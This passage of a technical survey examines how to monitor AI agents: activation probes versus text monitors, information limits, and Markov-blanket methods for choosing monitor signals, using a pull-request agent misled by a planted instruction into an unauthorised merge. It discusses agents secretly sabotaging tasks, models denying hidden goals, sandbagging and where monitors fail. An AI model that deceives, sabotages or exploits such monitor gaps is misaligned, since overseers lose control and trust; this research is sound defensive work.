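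The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares the last token of the user's request, by which point the model has read the whole request, with the last token of the chat template (the fixed text that formats a conversation), just before the reply begins. The model's first word comes directly from its activations at the second position, so its decision about how to start must be present there. The probe in the pull-request example also reads activations just before the agent starts to write.

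A probe can also pool evidence from many tokens and layers. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues use six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. Their simplest design trains a separate linear probe for each layer at a single token and averages the scores of the probes that fit the training data well enough. Their larger "axial" probe is a small Transformer that combines activations across tokens and then across layers. After each of the agent's tool calls, they append the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The final score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers, which cancels anything in the context that raises or lowers both.

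### The information ceiling

Activations are a product of the model's input, and this limits what they can add. Let O be everything fed to the model up to the moment of measurement, including the text it has written itself, and let A = f(O) be the activation, where f is the model's fixed computation. Gao shows that if f is deterministic, then

I(Y; A | O) = 0.

The proof takes a few lines. Once O has a particular value o, A can only be f(o), so Pr(A = f(o) | o) = 1. It follows that

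Pr(Y, A | o) = Pr(Y | o) = Pr(Y | o) · Pr(A | o).

The fraction inside the logarithm in the definition of conditional mutual information is therefore 1, so every term of the sum is 0. Someone who has the whole input and can redo the model's computation learns nothing new from seeing the result. Any alarm rule h(A) is also a rule on the input, h(f(O)), so the best rule based on O is at least as good as the best rule based on A.

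A model usually picks its words partly at random, but the argument still holds because O includes those words. The argument assumes one fixed model. Two models with different parameters can produce different activations from the same text, so a monitor for both would also need the model's identity as an input.

Probes can still help in practice, and one reason is that a monitor rarely has all of O. Write V for what the pull-request monitor can see: the task text, the reasoning and the calls. In the example's graph, the probe score tells the monitor about the merge only by way of the hidden instruction, so

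I(Probe; Y | V) ≤ I(H; Y | V).

The probe can give the monitor at most as much information about the agent's behaviour as the file would. Suppose that among reviews that look alike to the monitor, 10% involve a hidden instruction, and that the agent makes an unauthorised merge in 50% of those and in 2% of the others. Knowing whether a review involves a hidden instruction (H) would then give the monitor 0.131 bits of information about whether the agent makes an unauthorised merge. A probe that fires on 80% of the reviews with an instruction and 5% of those without one would give it 0.070 bits, a little over half as much, without the monitor having to handle the file.

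The other reason is that real monitors have limited computing power and training data. A monitor with the complete text might need to run a model as large as the agent's to work out what the activation already contains. A probe can therefore beat a text reader that uses far more compute, even if the probe has no information the reader lacks.

The two cases call for different remedies. If the text monitor is missing an input, the team can supply it, but a better monitor can't make up for its absence. If the monitor has the input but interprets it poorly, a better one may match the probe. Gao therefore asks developers to state when O leaves out something the activation depends on. He also separates two claims that a good probe score might support. If the probe ranks new cases well, the activations contain usable information about the target. To show that the probe adds predictive value, developers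 must also show that it beats a competitive text reader that has the information available at the same moment.

### Original runs compared with replays

If a reader could recompute what the activations contain, activations from the original run should not be especially valuable to a monitor. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. The models read anecdotes from an online forum and judged whether the author of each was in the wrong. Each prompt included the user's own opinion as a hint, and the researchers kept only cases where the model gave the answer the user favoured. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

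Their monitor is more flexible than a probe. It is a small set of extra weights attached to the model, which switch on only after the original exchange has finished and then answer a yes-or-no question about it. It can use the stored activations from every layer and token. To check that it could detect something absent from the text, the researchers added a random vector to the activations with either a positive or a negative sign, and the monitor learned to distinguish the two.

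They then trained four monitors to predict what happened in the original run, one on the original run itself and one on each of three replays through the same model. The first replay paraphrased the user's text. The "serialized" replay kept every word but packed the exchange into a single message. The "system-prompted" replay kept the words and the format but added an opening note saying the conversation was a recording.

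| AUROC | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer probabilities only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original run beat the best replay by 0.004 to 0.014, and for Gemma 4 12B the confidence interval on that difference included zero. A gap this small is roughly what the information ceiling implies, because the serialized and system-prompted replays contain the full text. An ideal monitor would lose nothing by using them, so the remaining gap comes from the limits of the monitor. Paraphrasing removes information, because a model's answer can depend on exact wording, and it reduced performance by 0.067 to 0.102.

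The signal in the last row of the table takes much less computation. It uses only how much more probability the model gave its chosen answer than the alternative, on the theory that a model which barely favoured the hinted answer would probably have answered differently without the hint. This signal came close to the trained monitors overall but was unreliable on the 13% to 18% of test examples where paraphrasing the anecdote changed whether the hint made a difference. Every method did worse on these examples, and the AUROC of the answer probabilities was as much as 0.275 lower than on the rest. The monitor with the original activations did best on them for all four models, often by a wider margin than before.

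Oldfield and colleagues also ran a test that resembles the pull-request example. An agent retrieves a pull request and has instructions to reject it unless the change is clearly worthwhile. A planted note says that a human reviewer has already approved the code and tells the agent to accept it. On Qwen3-14B, the original run gave an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.93 for the best replay and 0.56 for the answer probabilities. On Gemma 4 12B, which had less than half as much training data, the answer probabilities scored 0.82 and the original run 0.80, a difference too small to be conclusive. The two larger models nearly always accepted or nearly always rejected, so the researchers could not use them.

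Unlike in the example, every monitor in the test had access to the planted note. The test therefore measures how much the original computation helps a monitor that already has the inputs, and it could help a monitor without the file much more. The models also answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the small advantage may not hold on long tasks.

### Probes that beat text readers

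Chan and colleagues compared their linear probe with readers that had the same request and the complete reasoning text. They tested open reasoning models whose extra training in maths and science had weakened their refusals. The scores below are for one of these models, s1.1-7B, on three sets of harmful requests. F1 here measures how well a monitor spots safe answers, combining precision (the share of answers flagged as safe that are safe) with recall (the share of safe answers that the monitor flags).

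| F1, in % | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harm classifier on the reasoning | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |

On a smaller set of 60 cases, the probe also beat seven computer science graduate students and the full GPT-4.1, which had the probe's 100 training examples in its prompt. The students who studied those examples did worse than those who did not, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. The text could be misleading. In one case, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not answer, but then answered.

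The probe's lead depends partly on the measure. F1 measures performance at a single threshold, while the area under the precision-recall curve covers all thresholds. On that second measure, a harm classifier applied to the reasoning paragraph by paragraph scored 61.1 against the probe's 54.2 on one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the two were about level on another. The probe could also predict early, though less accurately. Its F1 rose from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 after the reasoning was complete.

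Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on far more data, up to 152,980 transcripts, most of them artificial conversations. Each transcript was labelled by whether the model's last response contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false. The researchers then tested the probes on agents doing office and coding work in two simulated settings, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to secretly complete a harmful side task.

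The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The gap was much wider when thresholds were set to flag only 1% of harmless steps. At those thresholds, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on the large open model Kimi K3. However, the researchers set the thresholds on the test data, so performance in deployment is likely to be lower.

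The text monitors were also at a disadvantage because they received the agent's actions but not its reasoning or its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this comparison because future models may not write readable reasoning. They do not compare the probes with a monitor that has the full trajectory, which in OpenAI's tests generally does better than one with actions alone. Several of the strongest commercial models also performed poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests.

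A separate test used denials whose text could not show whether they were lies. Eight models were each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. When two of them deny the same goal, one can be lying and the other telling the truth in nearly identical words. A probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. This is compatible with the information ceiling because the difference lies in the models' parameters, which a reader of the text does not have.

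Results varied more across the eight models. Five had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997, two were a little above 0.80, and one, trained to underperform at maths, was at 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last model may not "believe" it has the goal unless the context contains an example of the behaviour. With such an example, its AUROC rose to 0.93. They also tested a baseline without a probe, in which they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared its probabilities for an admission and a denial. The median AUROC was 0.913, slightly above the axial probe's 0.908. This information could therefore be obtained without a probe, although the best probes beat the same baseline in the sabotage tests at a 1% false-alarm rate.

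### Harm readers that do no better than refusals

Mishra and colleagues reached a much less favourable result. They tested how well 38 activation readers on 15 open models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Every reader was nearly perfect on familiar data, so they used 2,248 requests reworded to look like the opposite class. For example, some harmful requests came with a respectable-sounding justification, and some harmless ones contained violent words.

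The researchers compared each reader with the model's own refusals, which they treated as a detector. The median refusal rate was 32% for harmful requests and 4.5% for harmless ones. The researchers set each reader's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused, then counted how many harmful requests it caught.

Latent Guard, a published monitor, compares the activation at the last token of the request with the average activations for harmful and harmless examples. It caught 23%. A linear probe with 2,000 training examples per class caught 31.5%, and a similar classifier that used only a numerical summary of the text caught 32.7%. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe content, caught 39.5%.

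When the researchers moved Latent Guard to the last template token, its catch rose to 44%, well above the refusals. But the model is about to reply at that point, so the reader might be picking up the model's plan to refuse and not a judgement of the request. To find out, they used requests on which two models, A and B, behave differently. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which the score built on A predicts A's own refusals on these requests, and π_BA the same for B. The test statistic is

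Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

Model A refuses exactly the requests that model B answers. If the two models' scores were the same judgement of the request, a score that predicted A's refusals well would predict B's equally badly, and Π would be 0. Π is positive when each score tracks its own model's refusals. On requests set aside for this test, Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply.

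The same pattern held for all 38 readers on the reworded requests. Every reader with Π of at least 0.25 outperformed the refusals, and no reader with Π of 0.18 or less gained more than about three percentage points over them at the median. Training the linear probe on more harm labels made it worse just before the reply. Its gain over the refusals fell from 8.2 points with 100 examples per class to −2.5 with 2,000, as the probe moved away from the model's decision.

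Part of the 44% also comes from how the researchers counted refusals, because they searched replies for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that the search counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others hedged or declined in different words, so the reader was often right about a refusal that the search had missed. When the model was actually willing to comply, a reader of its plan had little to detect. For three models examined closely, between 366 and 568 of the 750 harmful requests with a persuasive justification got past the model itself, Latent Guard at both positions, and Llama Guard 3.

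The probes did have one clear advantage over text classifiers. On those persuasive requests, the linear probe applied at the end of the request had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the text classifier trained on the same data. More complex probes that pool many tokens might do even better, but Mishra and colleagues did not test any.

### Whether target and comparator explain the conflict

| Work | Target | What the rival had | Result for activations |
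|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Whether the model's answer will be unsafe | The request and all the reasoning | Ahead on F1, mixed across thresholds |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Whether an agent is pursuing a secret task | Actions, without reasoning or system prompt | Slightly ahead on AUROC, far ahead at 1% false alarms |
| Mishra and colleagues | Whether a request is harmful | The request, or the model's own refusal | Ahead only when following the model's decision |
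| Oldfield and colleagues | Whether a hint changed the answer | The same model's activations in a replay | Ahead by at most 0.014 |

Much of the difference between the two results comes from what the readers were meant to detect. A model's activations just before the reply are good evidence of what it will do, including whether it will comply with a request, but they have no special connection to whether the request is harmful, which is a fact about the text. This helped Chan and colleagues, who wanted to predict whether the model would comply. It counted against the readers in Mishra and colleagues' tests, which needed a check that was independent of the model's decision.

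The choice of comparison monitors partly explains the sabotage result, because the agents had read instructions that the text monitors never received. But Chan and colleagues' probe beat readers with the complete text, so that gap must come from the readers' limits, and a stronger reader might narrow it. In support of this, Oldfield and colleagues point to recent experiments in which methods with access to activations predicted a model's behaviour no better than text-only methods.

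The harm probes also had far less training data, at most 4,000 examples compared with about 150,000 for the sabotage probes. Chan and colleagues tested on the kinds of request they had trained on, while Mishra and colleagues deliberately changed the wording. A probe can also succeed by learning accidental features of its training data. None of the four teams ran a cleaner test, which would keep the target and the cases the same and compare a probe with text monitors given the actions, then the reasoning, then everything the agent had read.

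For the pull-request monitor, the conditions mostly favour a probe, because the target is the agent's own future action and the monitor lacks a file that influences it. The choice of what to train the probe to detect still matters. If the hidden instruction says that a human has already approved the change, the agent may treat the merge as authorised. A probe trained to detect statements the model believes are false would then miss the merge, because the agent wouldn't be saying anything it believes is false. A probe trained on past unauthorised merges might still work, because it only has to detect that a merge is coming in a situation like the earlier ones.

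### Architecture, training and the loss of a signal

A probe can only use information that training has left in a readable form in the model's activations. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), Carmichael, an independent researcher, examined when training does this. The probe's target was the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave the correct next token a low probability. This loss measures ordinary prediction errors, not harm.

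He first asked how much a linear probe adds to the model's visible confidence, the probability of its top choice. In the small model GPT-2, the rank correlation between probe score and loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after he controlled for confidence and the length of the activation vector. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed 60.3% of the probe's apparent signal on average. Answer probabilities and self-reports were also strong alternatives to probes in the experiments above, so a team with access to the model's output probabilities should compare any probe with them.

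The main evidence comes from Pythia, a suite of open models of different sizes trained on the same data with nearly the same method. Six of the configurations kept a controlled correlation between 0.21 and 0.38. Three training runs fell to about 0.10, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. All three had 24 layers and 16 attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens). The affected models had 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but a model between those sizes, with 1 billion, kept its signal, so size was not the cause. More flexible, nonlinear probes did not recover the lost signal.

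Copies of the models saved during training show that the signal was present early on, when the correlation was 0.315 in the 1-billion model and 0.297 in the 1.4-billion one. Both correlations fell in the middle of training. The smaller model's then recovered to 0.246, while the larger model's ended at 0.106. Over the same period, the larger model became better than the smaller one at predicting text, so a developer who tracked only its performance would not have seen that a probe was about to stop working.

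The work's title overstates the evidence. No other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the results cannot separate the effects of the two, and the comparison covers only nine runs. Training also matters, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector size, yet their correlations are 0.313 and 0.093. Carmichael accepts that a different training method can change which designs lose the signal.

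The correlation fell from 0.286 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to 0.091 in the 3-billion version, so a team that upgraded to the larger, more capable model would have lost most of this signal. Nobody has shown that signals of sabotage or deception disappear in the same way, and probes generally worked better on larger models in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, but the Llama results are a reason to check.

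## When a set of signals is enough according to the Markov condition

Some questions about an agent have a definite answer at every moment, such as whether a maintainer has approved the change the agent is preparing to merge. If two histories produce the same signals but have different answers, no monitor that receives only those signals can be right about both.

Ferrando turns this into a definition. Let τ be a history, meaning everything that has happened so far. Let view(τ) be the part of it that the monitor receives and answer(τ) the correct answer. The view is property-sufficient if, for any two histories τ and τ′ that can occur in the deployment,

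view(τ) = view(τ′) ⟹ answer(τ) = answer(τ′),

so histories that look alike must have the same answer. A monitor that is always right exists if and only if this condition holds. A monitor gives one verdict per view, so if it is always right, equal views must have equal answers. Conversely, if the condition holds, the monitor can take any history that produces its current view and give that history's answer, because all the others agree.

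If the pull-request monitor receives a list of approvals without pull-request numbers, it cannot tell whether a maintainer approved pull request 12, which an agent is about to merge, or pull request 13. Adding the number solves the problem. The monitor does not need the maintainer's credentials if a trusted program checks them and passes on a yes or no for that pull request. The agent's own statement that it has approval would not be enough.

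Dropping events to save money can also change the monitor's answer. If a rule requires an approval within the last six events and the monitor discards diagnostic messages, an older approval can wrongly satisfy the rule.

The hidden instruction is a harder case because, without the opened file, the monitor cannot determine for certain whether the agent has read an outsider's instruction to merge. The monitor could treat every review with an unseen file as suspect, which would catch all planted instructions but also flag every harmless file. Or the team could let the agent open only files that the team wrote. No possible history would then contain an outsider's instruction, so the same view would be sufficient unless someone later gave the agent a web browser.

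### From answers to probabilities

Whether the agent will make an unauthorised merge has no definite answer beforehand, because the same agent may merge in one run and stop in another. But the definition still works if the "answer" is the risk, Pr(Y = 1 | τ). Histories that look alike must then carry the same risk. This is full sufficiency, or in symbols,

Pr(Y = 1 | S, everything else knowable) = Pr(Y = 1 | S).

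In the numerical example used for the probe, 10% of the reviews that the monitor can't distinguish involve a hidden instruction. The risk is 50% for those reviews and 2% for the rest, so the monitor's best estimate for all of them is 6.8%. That estimate is correct on average, but it is about seven times too low for the reviews with a hidden instruction and more than three times too high for the others. An insufficient set of signals can therefore still give accurate average risks while failing to separate cases that a monitor with more information would treat differently.

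Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, express the condition as an amount of information. If T is the whole collection of candidate signals and M is a subset of it, M is a Markov blanket of Y within T exactly when

I(Y; T | M) = 0,

so the full collection adds nothing to M. Any larger set that contains a blanket is also a blanket.

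### The blanket of a future event

The merge has not yet happened when the monitor decides, so its direct causes (Task, H, Reasoning and Calls) are a sufficient set of signals for predicting it, provided the monitor measures all of them.

If the monitor has all four, the probe and the logs add no information about the merge. Every path from the probe score to the merge first passes through H or Task, so knowing H and Task blocks every such path. Information about who planted the instruction, or why, also adds nothing if those facts affect the merge only through the file's contents. This argument uses only the Markov condition, and faithfulness is needed only to show that no smaller set would be enough.

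A monitor without the file lacks one of the four causes, but a designer can sometimes avoid this problem by having the monitor decide later. Suppose the monitor waits until the agent issues the merge call and holds that call back. The graph then needs a variable for the merge call, with arrows from Task, H, Reasoning and Calls. If the server carries out every merge call it receives, Y's only direct causes are the merge call and Task, which determines whether the agent had authority. The hidden instruction can influence Y only through the call, so the monitor no longer needs to see the instruction. This is a formal version of Anthropic's argument for withholding file contents from its classifier. The team loses early warning, however, and must be able to hold back every merge call.

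### The blanket of a state that already exists

Let D = 1 if the agent intends to mislead the team. Suppose that only the hidden instruction can produce this intention, and that the intention affects the reasoning text and the probe score. We then add arrows to the graph from H to D and from D to Reasoning and Probe.

Under Yu and colleagues' rule, the boundary of D contains its cause (H), its effects (Reasoning and Probe), and Task, which influences both effects. The boundary of the future merge is the same, except that it contains Calls instead of Probe.

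The calls add nothing about D beyond the reasoning text because, in this graph, they only carry out the plan written there. If the agent could act on its intention without writing it down, D would have an arrow to Calls, and the monitor would need the calls too. It would also need them in an audit after the merge if the intention influenced the merge, because the merge would then be a symptom of the intention, and the calls would be another possible cause of it.

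The task text belongs in the boundary even though it carries no information about D by itself, so a team that tested its signals one at a time would discard it. Suppose 10% of agents intend to deceive, and 90% of those write guarded prose. Among honest agents, 60% write guardedly when the task requires confidentiality and 5% otherwise. Given guarded prose, the probability of deception is 14% on a confidential task and 67% on an ordinary one. If half of all tasks are confidential, a monitor without the task text would estimate 24% in both cases.

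### A language model's next output

For a language model's next token, the direct causes are well known. The network computes its activations from the tokens it has received. The last activation determines a score for every possible next token, and the sampling settings turn those scores into probabilities, from which a program draws one token. Apart from small rounding differences between machines,

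Pr(next token | tokens, weights, settings, anything earlier) = Pr(next token | tokens, weights, settings).

Earlier events can affect the next token only through the tokens or the weights. Once a monitor has the tokens, weights and settings, knowing who wrote an instruction, how the developer trained the model, or what the model computed ten turns ago doesn't help it predict the next token. The tokens must be those the model received, including its system prompt and any summary that has replaced older text. Weights and settings stay the same within one deployment, so a monitor needs them as signals only if it covers several models or the developer changes them.

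This set does not cover what the environment does next. Two runs could have identical tokens even though an engineer has switched off the code server's merge protection in only one of them. The agent is equally likely to issue a merge call in both, but the merge succeeds only in the run without protection. A monitor that predicts completed merges therefore also needs the server's settings. To predict several turns ahead, it needs whatever else determines the tool returns in those turns.

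The full token history is also very hard to use. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁵¹ different texts of only ten tokens. An agent's exact history will almost never recur, so a team can't estimate the risk by counting what followed the same history in the past.

A team that has the weights could restart the agent from its current position many times and count the merges. With 50 continuations, an estimate of 6.8% would have a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. The team would also have to pay for all 50 and run them against a realistic copy of the server, so that they don't merge anything on the real one.

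A team could instead give the monitor only the prompt X and the chain of thought Z. According to *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), adding the chain of thought to the prompt can help the monitor only if I(Z; O | X) is greater than zero, where O is the model's output.

### Why a model can have several Markov boundaries

In the example graph, Calls belongs to the merge's boundary and Logs does not. But if the logging software copies every call word for word, the logs predict the merge exactly as well as the calls do. The merge then has two boundaries. One consists of Task, H, Reasoning and Calls, and the other has Logs in place of Calls. If a team found that each of these two signals adds no information given the other, and removed both as redundant, it would lose the information they share about the merge.

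A copy breaks faithfulness because it creates an independence that does not follow from the graph. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes the general pattern with a chain A → B → C, in which B is a fixed function of A. The graph implies that C is independent of A given B. Because A determines B, C is also independent of B given A. Ordinary d-separation does not capture this second independence, but an extended rule called D-separation, with a capital D, can.

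Redrawing the arrows does not help. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a list of numbers, its average, and a third variable equal to the average plus noise. The third variable is independent of the list given the average, and of the average given the list. Any causal graph with both of these independences would also imply that the third variable is independent of the list and the average together, which is false, so no causal graph of these variables can match their independences exactly.

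A Transformer has many such relations, because each layer is a fixed function of the one before it. With the weights fixed, a monitor could predict the next token equally well from the tokens, from all the activations of any one layer, or from the final layer's activation at the last token alone. Each of these is a Markov blanket of the next token. The final layer's activation at the last token is also a Markov boundary, and the tokens contain another, because they are enough without any activations.

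The final activation at one token is also enough, in principle, to predict events further ahead, even though later computation can draw on earlier positions. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, different prompts produce different activations at the last token. In principle, that activation therefore identifies the whole prompt and can replace it for any prediction.

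The proof treats the distance between two different prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The first case is impossible because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different activations. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore give them different activations with probability one. This remains true after training, because gradient descent can't compress a region with volume into a set without any.

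The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round, so Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions directly. They found none among about 5 billion pairs of prompts, and none in versions of several models with coarsely rounded weights. Given the activations at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small, their algorithm recovered the full text of 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds on average. They leave to future work an efficient method that uses only the last activation.

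*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output probabilities, which would mean that the complete list of next-token probabilities also identifies the prompt.

These results concern what information is present in principle, and a linear probe may still be unable to read it. They also have a practical consequence for privacy. With a probe, the monitor doesn't have to handle the opened file, but a team that stores the activations used to compute the score may in effect be storing the file. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations deserve the same data protection as the text.

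The general conditions for a Markov boundary to be unique are well understood. According to *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026), the blanket in a causal graph is unique under faithfulness. *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) gives the broader condition, the intersection property: if Y is independent of A given B, and of B given A, then Y is independent of A and B together. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) reports that a version of this property rarely holds for embeddings, the vectors that models use to represent words and texts.

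Wang and Wang provide a test for whether the boundary is unique. They call a signal essential if Y still depends on it given all the other signals. The essential signals are those that appear in every boundary, and the boundary is unique exactly when the essential signals form a blanket by themselves. If Logs copies Calls, neither is essential. Task, H and Reasoning are essential, but those three do not form a blanket by themselves, so the boundary is not unique.

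They also prove that adding a little noise to every signal outside one boundary makes that boundary the only one. For example, Calls becomes the only boundary if a few log entries are garbled, and Logs does if a few calls go missing from the monitor's feed. The boundary a team finds in its data may therefore depend on which copy it recorded more cleanly, so the result is weak evidence about which signal causes the merge. When there are several boundaries, the designer can choose among them by cost, timing or resistance to tampering.

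Even a unique boundary can contain more detail than the monitor needs. *Top-Level Operational Equilibrium* (2026) gives an example with two queues in series. The blanket of the load on the system contains both queue lengths, but their total is enough. Similarly, the monitor in the pull-request example might need only a reliable statement of which merges the task authorises, not the whole task text.

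### When the latest observation is not enough

An agent's latest action may look harmless even though its earlier ones did not. A hidden Markov model handles this by assuming that the system is always in one of several hidden states. It moves between them with certain probabilities and emits an observation that depends on its current state. Given the current state, the future is independent of the past, but the monitor cannot see the state. It therefore carries a belief, which is a probability for each state, and updates it after every observation:

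new belief(s′) ∝ Pr(observation | s′) · Σₛ Pr(s → s′) · old belief(s).

The sum moves the old belief one step forward in time. The first factor then gives more weight to states in which the new observation is likely, and the monitor rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose an agent either has or has not read a hidden instruction, and this doesn't change during the review. The monitor starts with a 10% probability that it has. In each turn, an agent that has read the instruction makes an odd call 40% of the time, and one that hasn't does so 10% of the time. The probability rises to 31% after one odd call and 64% after a second, then falls to 54% after an ordinary call. A monitor that used only this last call would put the probability at 7%. If the merge risk is 50% for an agent that has read the instruction and 2% for one that hasn't, the estimated risk is 28% with the full sequence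 and about 5% with the last call alone.

If the model is correct, the belief is a sufficient signal. Two histories that lead to the same belief have the same risk, so the monitor can discard the old observations after each update. Skurka and colleagues show that when a hidden Markov model correctly describes the system, the ideal monitor updates the belief this way and averages the risk over the hidden states.

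In practice, a team has to estimate the probabilities from data. To allow for errors in the estimates, Skurka and colleagues use an interval hidden Markov model, which gives each transition a range of probabilities. Their monitor reports the highest risk that any model within those ranges gives. If the true model lies within those ranges, the reported risk is never below the ideal monitor's.

Every range starts out wide and narrows as data arrive. Suppose a range runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and has a weight of 10 earlier samples. In 90 new visits to a state, the system makes the transition 27 times. The new lower end is (10 × 0.1 + 27)/100 = 0.28 and the upper end is (10 × 0.9 + 27)/100 = 0.36. When new data conflict with a range, the procedure gives the old range less weight. It also compares the highest and lowest possible risks for sample sequences and collects more data where the two are far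 apart. With unlimited data and a correct list of states, the ranges converge to the true probabilities.

The team tested this on simulations of the runway problem, on two robots where one observes the other, and on the game of snakes and ladders. In one robot test, an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk for almost half the sequences, while the interval version almost always overestimated it. In most tests, the interval monitor missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal monitor and raised only modestly more false alarms. Two methods that learned directly from observations were less accurate, though one was designed for systems without random behaviour.

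Making the monitor more cautious also made it slower. On one robot test, it took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary model and 0.003 for a simple regression.

The results were weaker when Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the variables that define the states. The convergence guarantee no longer applied, and in snakes and ladders the interval monitor underestimated the risk for some sequences. The method also did not finish within 12 hours on the largest runway model, which has 21,520 states, and the researchers describe the learned monitors for the biggest models as far from ideal.

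These limits matter for language-model agents because nobody has a complete list of their states. A team could use two crude states, as in the example above, and the belief would still combine evidence over time. But the guarantee would not hold, and the team would need training runs in which it knew which state the agent was in.

### Signals that stay valid when conditions change

A Markov blanket gives the best predictions under the conditions in which the team collected its data. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, show that the same set can do badly elsewhere. A simplified version of their example has a target Y with one cause C and one effect E:

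Y = C + noise
E = Y + K + noise

C and the noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. K is a shift that depends on the environment. If K is always 0 in training, the best prediction of Y is the average of C and E, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Using only C gives an error of 1. If K becomes 10 after deployment, the error of the average rises to 25.5, while the error with C alone stays at 1.

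Varied training data reduce the problem. If K has variance v across the training environments, ordinary regression gives C a weight of (1 + v)/(2 + v) and E a weight of 1/(2 + v). With v = 98, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, so the regression barely uses E.

Pfister and colleagues define a stable blanket, which deliberately excludes such signals. To find it, one first removes every effect of the target that outside changes act on directly, and everything downstream of those effects. The stable blanket is the smallest set of the remaining signals that makes the target independent of the other remaining signals. It contains the target's direct causes, its remaining direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Among the sets whose relation to the target stays the same in every environment considered, it predicts the target with the lowest mean squared error. It equals the Markov boundary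 if nothing changes, and contains only the direct causes if changes affect every signal.

Suppose the developer changes the prompt so that the agent writes much shorter reasoning. The stable blanket of D, the intention to deceive, then keeps H, Probe and Task but excludes the reasoning text and the calls and logs that follow from it. If the change also alters the activations that the probe reads, the blanket also excludes Probe, and the monitor has to infer the agent's intention from the hidden instruction alone. That relation would be stable, but the monitor in the example cannot see the instruction.

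The theory assumes that no change acts on the target directly. A new prompt format might satisfy this, but a new model probably wouldn't, because training can make an agent more or less inclined to deceive in the same circumstances. A team that replaces the model therefore can't rely on a stable blanket found for the old one.

When the target is a future merge, none of the monitor's signals can be effects of it, so the stable blanket and the Markov boundary are the same set if the monitor measures all the direct causes. If the monitor doesn't measure the file, though, even a direct cause can become unreliable. Suppose the new prompt makes agents write "ready to merge" in ordinary reviews. The phrase becomes weaker evidence that the agent has read a hidden instruction, so the same reasoning text, task and calls indicate a lower risk of an unauthorised merge than before. In the graph, Reasoning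 is a collider between the prompt change and H.

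## Choosing a smaller set of signals from data

A team that knew the full causal graph could read the Markov boundary from it. In practice, the team must use a record of past cases to decide which signals to drop from a long list of candidates. The method depends on whether the target has a definite answer or only a probability when the monitor decides.

### Covering pairs for exact verdicts

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives a method for definite answers. A team using it lists every situation that can occur and marks each one "allow" or "refuse". Under Ferrando's condition, no "allow" situation may look the same to the monitor as a "refuse" situation. The team therefore lists every pair of situations that need opposite verdicts and notes which pairs each signal distinguishes. A set of signals is sufficient exactly when its signals together distinguish every pair.

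Suppose the agent is about to merge pull request 12, and four situations are possible:

- A: a maintainer approved request 12 and nobody has changed it since (allow);
- B: a maintainer approved request 12, but the contributor then changed it (refuse);
- C: a maintainer approved only request 13 (refuse);
- D: nobody has approved anything (refuse).

The pairs that need opposite verdicts are A–B, A–C and A–D.

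| Signal | A | B | C | D | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
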